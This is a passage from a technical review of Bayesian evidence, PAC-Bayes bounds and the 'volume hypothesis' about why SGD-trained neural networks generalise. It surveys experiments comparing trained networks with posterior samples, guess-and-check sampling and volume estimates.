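Adjusting too many of the prior's parameters causes overfitting. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained it by maximising the evidence on 50 points. The prior became concentrated on functions that fitted those points, and the predictions elsewhere were wrong and overconfident. In the extreme case, where the prior contains only one overfitted network, the divergence term is zero and the free energy is very low.

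This failure does not contradict the PAC-Bayes bound, which requires a prior chosen before seeing the data. Comparing k models adds log k to the free energy in each bound. For 1,000 models this is only 6.9, which is small compared with the 2,000 in the earlier example. Adjusting the prior continuously means choosing from an infinite set, so this argument no longer gives any guarantee. Even for two fixed models, upper bounds of 0.74 and 0.90 on the test loss do not establish which model has the lower loss.

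### The conditional evidence and the replies

Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early predictions. Their conditional evidence keeps only the later terms of the sum:

log p(examples m to n | examples 1 to m − 1).

In the wave example with m = 85, the conditional evidence favoured the nine-frequency model by 28.9 to 11.5. Across the 25 image networks, it correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low prior precisions. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation. In deep kernel learning, which passes the inputs of a Gaussian process through a neural network, maximising the conditional evidence gave better predictions than maximising the full evidence when data were scarce. The difference shrank as the training set grew.

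For image networks, Lotfi and colleagues' procedure is close to ordinary validation. They fitted each network to 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the width of the approximate posterior, and scored the network's combined predictions on the remaining 15%. They acknowledge the resemblance to cross-validation, and in their tests the validation loss of the combined predictions correlated with accuracy about as well as the conditional evidence did. The main practical advantage of the conditional evidence is that it can be used to tune thousands of hyperparameters by gradient descent.

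Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, objects that the conditional evidence can fail in the same way as the full evidence, because it is also an area under part of the learning curve. Suppose one model's loss is 0.05 higher than another's on examples 80 to 94 but 0.05 lower on examples 95 to 99. The first model now predicts better, but its conditional evidence from example 80 onwards is lower by 0.5. Kirsch separates two causes of poor prediction: a prior that conflicts with the data, whose effect fades as data accumulate, and a model that cannot represent the truth, whose effect remains. If the model with the worse prior is also closer to the truth, both versions of the evidence can select the wrong model on a small dataset.

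*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the full evidence because a high value provides PAC-Bayes guarantees, and considers the debate far from settled. The guarantees are valid, but they show only that a model with very high evidence, chosen in advance, will predict well. The models in Lotfi and colleagues' examples have mediocre evidence, so their bounds are too loose to rule out good or bad predictions.

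### When the free energy is only a bound

For a neural network, we can usually compute only a variational estimate of the free energy. The effect of the gap between this estimate and the true free energy depends on what the estimate is used for.

The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every trial distribution q, so the variational free energy gives a bound on the test loss of networks drawn from q. A poor approximation to the posterior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. In the ten-class example, a gap of 1,000 between the variational and exact free energies would raise the bound from 0.74 to 1.06. The bound also holds for the average test loss of the exact posterior, because its free energy is lower.

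Predicted learning curves are less reliable. A constant gap between the variational and exact free energies leaves the slope unchanged, but a gap that grows with n adds its increase per example to the estimated test loss. When a wide network's factorised posterior collapses to the prior, each new example raises the variational free energy by the average loss of a network drawn from the prior. The predicted learning curve is then flat, even though the exact posterior's test loss may be falling.

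When two models are ranked by free energy, the error in the log odds is the difference between their gaps, which can be large even if both models are equally good. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this for the Laplace approximation, using noisy observations of sin(w) and a uniform prior on w between −α and α. Widening the prior adds equivalent peaks to the posterior, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate includes only one peak, so a tenfold wider prior lowers its log evidence by about 2.3. A variational Gaussian confined to one peak has the same defect, which in neural networks grows with the network's width.

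Lowering the variational free energy does not always lower the test error. If the prior is adjustable, an optimiser can move both the prior and the trial distribution onto one overfitted solution. This removes the divergence between them, so the free energy falls without any improvement in test error.

Researchers can measure the gap if they also have a lower bound on the free energy. Grosse and colleagues showed in 2015 that annealed importance sampling, which moves samples gradually from the prior to the posterior, can give both upper and lower bounds. If the resulting intervals for two models do not overlap, researchers can tell which model has the lower true free energy. But the method typically needs gradients over the full dataset, and Lotfi and colleagues report no successful use on networks with millions of weights. At that size, researchers usually cannot tell whether a difference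 between two variational free energies comes from the models or from the approximation.

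## Does ordinary training choose solutions by their prior volume?

Even an exact free energy describes only networks drawn from the posterior. Rubin and colleagues tested their thresholds on networks trained by Langevin dynamics, which samples the posterior if it runs for long enough. Most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient of the loss on small random batches of data, or a variant such as Adam, and they stop long before equilibrium. Applying a posterior-based threshold to their networks also assumes that training finds each function about as often as sampling from the posterior would. For functions that fit the data equally well, this means training finds them in proportion to their prior volume.

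### Two forms of the hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of this "volume hypothesis". In the strong version, training samples from the posterior. In the basin version, the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior volume, but the weights within the region can follow a different distribution.

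If the prior is the distribution of initial weights, the log odds of ending in region A instead of region B split exactly into two terms:

log [Pr_train(A)/Pr_train(B)] = log [Pr_prior(A)/Pr_prior(B)] + log [ρ_A/ρ_B].

Here ρ_A is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density in A. Before training, ρ is 1 everywhere. If A and B fit the data equally well, the strong version requires the last term to be zero after training. Scherlis and Belrose also propose a weaker version, in which the volume term only has to be larger than the density term.

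The strong version fails even for a quadratic loss. If two weights have curvatures 1 and 4 and each starts from a standard Gaussian, gradient descent with very small steps shrinks the spread of each weight as e^(−ht), where h is its curvature. At t = 2, the first weight's distribution is about 400 times as wide as the second's, whereas in a posterior dominated by the data it would be only twice as wide.

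Noise can correct this. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate eventually fluctuates around an optimum, and that with suitable settings the distribution of its weights approximates the posterior. With ordinary settings, the noise tends to be stronger in steep directions, so the match is poor.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that a sample from the posterior lands in the basin around a given minimum with probability proportional to that basin's evidence. For gradient descent, the probability depends instead on which starting points lead there. Suppose a single weight starts at a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. The loss is zero from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.80 to 0.81, with a peak between them at 0.55. Drawing random values from the same range until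 the loss is zero ends in the wider interval 95% of the time. Gradient descent ends there only 55% of the time, because it reaches that interval from any starting point below the peak.

A distortion of this size would hardly matter if the volumes differed by a factor of 10²⁰. But a network has many weights, and distortions can multiply across dimensions just as volumes do. Only experiments can show whether the total distortion is larger than the difference in volume.

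Even quite large distortions of a probability may have little effect on the threshold P*, because P* depends on the probability's logarithm. If training finds aligned networks e^D times as often as the posterior does, the lower bound on the sample size falls by 2κD/k. In the earlier example, with a prior probability of e⁻⁵⁰, k = 2 and κ = 1, finding them ten times as often lowers the bound from 50 examples to 47.7. Halving the bound would take a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

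### Simple functions have more prior volume

The hypothesis could explain generalisation only if accurate functions have more prior volume than the many inaccurate ones that also fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues examined this in their work on an inbuilt Occam's razor, using Boolean functions of seven bits. Each function assigns a 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. A function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and it is simple if a compression algorithm can shorten that string. The researchers measured complexity with K, a score based on Lempel–Ziv compression.

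For standard random networks, the prior probability of a function with complexity K falls roughly as 2^(−K). The number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. By contrast, a function drawn uniformly at random would almost always be complex.

An idealised calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to each of 128 complexity levels and the target has K = 30. The target's prior probability is then 2⁻³⁷. After 64 training labels, the unrelated functions that still fit have a total prior probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴, so the posterior favours the target over all of them by 2²⁷ to 1. Under a uniform prior, the odds are 2⁶⁴ to 1 against the target. Some test error can persist because functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs can also fit the training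 labels.

Mingard and colleagues then varied the strength of this bias by changing the standard deviation σ of the initial weights. In networks with tanh activation, a larger σ makes complex functions more common. They trained networks with ten layers of 40 neurons on 64 of the 128 inputs until the training error reached zero, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with σ = 8 had much higher test errors than those with σ = 1 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

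The bias at σ = 8 was weaker but still large, with the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Even so, it did not outweigh the number of complex functions. A bias towards simplicity can therefore be too weak to ensure good generalisation.

To predict the outcome of training, they multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by a likelihood:

Pr(K | data) ∝ Pr_prior(K) · (1 − ε_K)^m.

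Here m is the number of training examples and ε_K is the error of the best functions at complexity K. The likelihood is the chance that a function with this error fits all m examples. They averaged the likelihood over the five most accurate functions they found at each complexity, and using one function or 50 made little difference. The predictions followed the main changes in 1,000 SGD runs across targets, training-set sizes and both values of σ.

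This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because the experimenters changed the prior and the trained networks changed as predicted. But σ also sets the starting point of training, so it could affect the path of SGD as well as the volumes. The comparison also groups functions by complexity, so SGD and the posterior could prefer different functions within a group. In larger experiments, on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, increasing σ or the depth also made generalisation worse, but the likelihoods could not be calculated for systems this large.

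### Comparing SGD with the posterior, function by function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made a finer comparison on real data. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, using 10,000 images and training until the training error was zero. They defined a network's function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They counted how often each function appeared in a million SGD runs and in a million samples from the posterior of the corresponding wide-network Gaussian process.

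SGD and posterior sampling found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. For the most common functions, the probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other, and a few dozen of these functions made up 90% of the total probability under each method. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

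Some of this agreement would occur between any two accurate learners. With fewer than two errors per 100 images, most functions differ from the correct labelling on only one or two images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so much of the agreement comes from both methods tending to misclassify the same images. But a third method they tested, the neural tangent kernel, agreed less well with SGD. This kernel approximates gradient descent with tiny steps in very wide networks. Its test error was 1.69%, yet the functions it found covered only 65.8% of the probability under SGD, so accuracy alone does not guarantee close agreement.

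Mingard and colleagues found similar but often looser correlations for other optimisers and architectures, including convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network on film reviews. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the posterior was the same. They treat such effects of training details as secondary because their main question is why overparameterised networks generalise at all, and a twofold change in error does not alter their answer.

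They explain the agreement by arguing that a function with an enormously larger volume should also attract more starting points. They compare this with the evolution of RNA shapes, where random searches tend to find the most common structures first, long before equilibrium. This argument requires large differences in volume, and label noise makes them smaller. When they randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels, the test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks' probability.

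The result supports using lazy-network posteriors for sample-size thresholds on clean, easy data. It does not test the larger claims about feature learning, because the Gaussian process has a fixed kernel.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the prior volume around a single trained network. They move in a straight line from its weights and find the distance at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, usually an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 from the original predictions. The neighbourhood consists of all points within this distance in each direction. The local volume is the probability of this neighbourhood under the initialisation distribution, which serves as the prior.

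For a uniform measure in n dimensions, the volume is

V = (volume of the unit ball) × E[rⁿ],

where the average is over random directions. Sampling directions therefore gives an unbiased estimate. In practice, the estimate is almost always far too small, because raising r to the power n lets extremely rare directions dominate the average.

For example, suppose an ellipsoid has 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 100. Its volume is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the unit ball. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short ones keep the distance to the surface at about 1.41 in nearly every direction. The typical estimate of the volume ratio is therefore 1.41¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. This is too small by a factor of 10⁸⁵⁰, and a few thousand more samples would hardly help.

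Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for this in the average. In large networks, they identify the flat directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate is too large by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^(−m). Each estimate is therefore in effect a lower bound on the volume, and a larger estimate is almost certainly better.

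For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability of drawing a network from this neighbourhood at random is

10^(−3.6 × 10⁸).

This is about 39 bits per weight. Language models typically work well with each weight stored in 16 bits, so 39 is surprisingly high. Some of the excess could come from weights that have grown far beyond their initial scale, which is improbable under the prior. The rest would mean the method still greatly underestimates the volume. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth.

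With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a random network's average loss is about 10.8 per token. The cross-entropy formula for P* then converts the figure into a plausible threshold of about 77 million tokens. Because the volume estimate is a lower bound, this threshold is an upper bound, and the true P* for reaching this neighbourhood could be much lower. The neighbourhood also excludes equivalent networks elsewhere, such as those with permuted neurons, and networks that predict equally well in a different way.

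Relative volumes may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until it began to overfit at about 30,000 steps.

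This result agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it does not test why SGD reaches one solution rather than another, because the poisoned network was trained with a different objective. A direct test, which Scherlis and Belrose suggest as future work, would measure the volume of starting points that lead to each solution.

### Guess and check

A more direct approach is to compare a trained network with one found by drawing random networks until one fits the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues called this sampling method "guess and check" in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They also tried other methods that do not use gradients, and concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. The narrow-teacher theorem gives a guarantee for guess and check.

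Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and attributed much of the similarity to a poor starting point for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. In a ReLU network, weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as every label is correct. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stops with some examples close to the decision boundary. Guess and check avoids this problem because rescaling a layer changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted labels.

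Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, all of which fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialisation, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed. Starting SGD from networks that guess and check had found also improved their accuracy in almost every case. Networks that generalise as well as the trained ones therefore make up a small part of the volume that fits the 16 images.

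They found different effects of width and depth:

- Wider networks generalised better with SGD. With guess and check, both the accuracy and the probability of fitting the data stayed about the same.
- Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and worse or no better with SGD.

They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but do not claim that depth is harmful with larger datasets.

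Guess and check also accepts any network with the correct training labels, whereas a cross-entropy posterior favours networks that are confident in them. Suppose that two networks have equal prior density, and that the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by 0.1 on each of 16 examples in the first network and by 3 in the second. Guess and check weights the networks equally, but a posterior with the ordinary likelihood gives the second almost 14,000 times as much weight. Peleg and Hein found that SGD also favours larger margins, especially in wide networks. Some of the gap they measured may therefore come from the all-or-nothing likelihood, and a posterior that rewards margins could be closer to SGD.

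The small datasets are another limitation. Random labels match all 16 examples in a two-class dataset about once in 65,000 attempts, and all 32 examples about once in four billion. Peleg and Hein could use no more than 32 MNIST images, which give even trained networks little information about the task.

### Matrix factorisation: width hurts and depth helps

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved results for a model simple enough to analyse. The model estimates an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. Its estimate is a product of weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them. Its error on measurements not used in training shows how well it generalises.

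The first theorem covers activations that are odd functions, such as tanh or no activation. As the width k grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The proof uses the wide-network limit, in which the entries of the product become independent Gaussians, so the measurements give no information about the unmeasured directions.

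The experiments used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. A rank-one matrix of this size has only nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements are typically enough for a learner that looks for low rank to recover it. A general 5 × 5 matrix has 25 degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements leave ten undetermined, and guess and check with a very wide network leaves those ten as random as they were before the measurements. For the linear and tanh networks, gradient descent from small initial weights generalised well at every width tested.

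For a prior of this kind, gradient descent can therefore succeed with fewer measurements than the posterior needs. It succeeded with 15, whereas the very wide posterior needs 25 to determine the matrix. The proof that a small prior probability prevents learning applies only to posterior samples.

However, the theorem does not compare the two methods at the same weight scale. It holds the variance parameter ν of the prior fixed as the network widens, whereas the gradient-descent guarantee that Alexander and colleagues cite requires an initial ν of order k^(−27/2) or less. A rough calculation for a two-layer linear network with m columns suggests that this matters. Under the prior, each entry of the product has variance ν²/m, so an ordinary Gaussian fluctuation produces a matrix of unit norm at a cost of m/2ν² in log probability. If the matrix has rank one, a single neuron can produce it at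 a cost of √(km)/ν. The single neuron is the cheaper route when

ν < ½√(m/k),

which is about 0.11 for 100 neurons and five columns. In this regime, the cost of a general matrix is proportional to the sum of its singular values, and minimising that sum is a standard way to recover low-rank matrices. A posterior with a prior as narrow as the initialisation might therefore also generalise. This is the same choice between a lazy and a specialised network that determined the threshold for the cubic target, and it shows how much a prediction can depend on which prior represents the training procedure.

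The second theorem, which concerns depth, assumes a linear network, a target matrix of rank one and unit norm, suitable measurements, and a prior rescaled so that the product of the weight matrices has unit norm. As the depth d grows, the probability that guess and check fits the data but generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the prior volume favours products that are nearly of rank one, like the target.

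In experiments with up to ten layers, guess and check approached the accuracy of gradient descent as depth increased, including with leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers. Depth had the opposite effect on Peleg and Hein's classifiers. Both results can be correct, because extra depth shifts prior volume towards certain functions, and how well these suit the task depends on the target. Alexander and colleagues also point out that their first theorem fixes the allowed training error in advance, so a much stricter limit might still lead to good generalisation at any given width.

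### Good solutions can have small volumes

People often combine the volume hypothesis with the claim that solutions with large volumes generalise best. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested the claim about generalisation by training networks on different amounts of data and measuring all their volumes on the same small training set. They defined a solution's volume as the size of the region around it where the training loss stays below 0.1, and sampled 500 directions for each measurement.

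On MNIST, networks trained on 60 images and networks trained on 60,000 both fitted the 60 images. The networks trained on 60,000 had a test accuracy of about 98%, compared with about 68% for the others, but their volumes, calculated from the loss on the 60 images, were much smaller. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. With little data, solutions that generalise well therefore exist but occupy little volume, which may be why training does not find them.

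Adding data shrinks the volume of almost every solution, but the volume of poor solutions shrinks faster. Free energy describes the same shift, from favouring crude, common solutions when data is scarce to favouring accurate, rarer ones as data increases. For image classifiers, Fan and colleagues found that the largest radius of the region around a trained network falls as a power of the dataset size. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data reduces the radius by about a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, this reduces the estimated volume by a factor of about 10^18,000.

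A small volume does not guarantee a good solution either. Adding mislabelled images to the training set shrank the volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, and the effect was noticeable when the mislabelled images equalled about 3% of the training set.

The pattern did not always hold when the networks learned to separate two spirals or to add numbers modulo 97. Training on larger datasets sometimes produced solutions that were not the largest available. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small solutions of similar quality, whose total volume is large. If so, the measurements do not contradict the hypothesis, but they cannot confirm it without a count of the solutions. In modular addition, the volume around the network's solution also fell steadily during the long delay before the network generalised, so a theory that treats grokking as a move to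 a more probable state must include the volume of all equivalent solutions.

Their estimates use straight lines from a single solution and share the sampling problem described above. Fan and colleagues rely on the differences in volume being larger than the errors in the estimates. That seems reasonable for the image classifiers, where the order of the volumes was consistent, but less reasonable for the spirals and modular addition, where changing the random seed affected the volumes as much as changing the amount of data did.

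### Does more data close the gap?

Studies with more data have found that typical networks that fit the data generalise better than Peleg and Hein reported. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that most of the volume with zero training error had high test accuracy for a small network on a spiral dataset, and that this accuracy rose with depth. Yang and others (2026) reported that typical low-loss networks generalised at least as well as carefully trained ones in many tasks.

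Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that training-set size explains the conflict. They studied ten-class image classifiers with between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so that volume is simply a count of networks. To reach datasets too large for guess and check, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm:

1. Start with a guess for the number of networks at each combination of training and test accuracy.
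2. Flip a few weights, and accept the change more readily if it leads to a combination with a lower estimated count.
3. Raise the estimate for the current combination, which discourages the search from returning.
4. When the search has visited all combinations about equally often, repeat with smaller adjustments.

The estimates then converge to the true counts, up to a common factor. The hardest cases took more than three weeks of computation.

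For each dataset, they compared the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among all networks that make no training errors. The table gives the results for their basic architecture, in per cent.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent, all data at once | Gradient descent, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
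| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The gap narrowed from 30 to 300 images for every architecture, dataset and training method. The trend was weaker from 300 to 600 images, where the gap to small-batch training widened slightly in three of the six cases, including the basic architecture on Fashion-MNIST. With more data, test accuracy also varied less among the networks that fit the training data, so the accuracy of a randomly chosen one became more predictable.

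Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Measuring the accuracy gap in percentage points somewhat exaggerates this trend, because the gap has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST with the basic architecture, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. But on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

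To judge a sample-size threshold, we can compare how much data random sampling and training need to reach the same accuracy. Interpolating in the table suggests that a typical fitting network needs about 190 MNIST images to match full-batch gradient descent on 30, and about 230 on Fashion-MNIST, which is six to eight times as many. To match gradient descent on 300 images, it needs more than 600 on both datasets. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate per doubling of the data, it would need about 1,200 on MNIST and 2,000 on Fashion-MNIST, or four to seven times as many. In these experiments, a threshold based on typical fitting networks would therefore overestimate how much data training needs, but have the right order of magnitude.

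These factors come from networks with two-valued weights and at most 600 training images. The sampling also ignores margins, as guess and check does. Greater width improved random sampling here, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments, while greater depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues regard these differences as specific to the networks and datasets. They also argue that simplicity bias is the more basic explanation, because the prior over functions, unlike generalisation, does not depend on the test data.

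### Equal accuracy from different networks

Even if training and random sampling give the same test accuracy, they may produce different networks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared, on modular arithmetic, networks sampled according to volume with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After both kinds had learned the task, the experimenters made them memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while the trained networks fell to about 75%. The sampled networks also used more independent directions in their attention and feed-forward layers, before and after this memorisation.

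This matters for the variational theory's predictions about individual neurons, which Rubin and colleagues tested only with Langevin training. If a network is trained with AdamW, correctly predicting when alignment appears would not be good evidence that the predictions about its neurons are also correct. Anyone relying on those predictions would need to measure the neurons separately.
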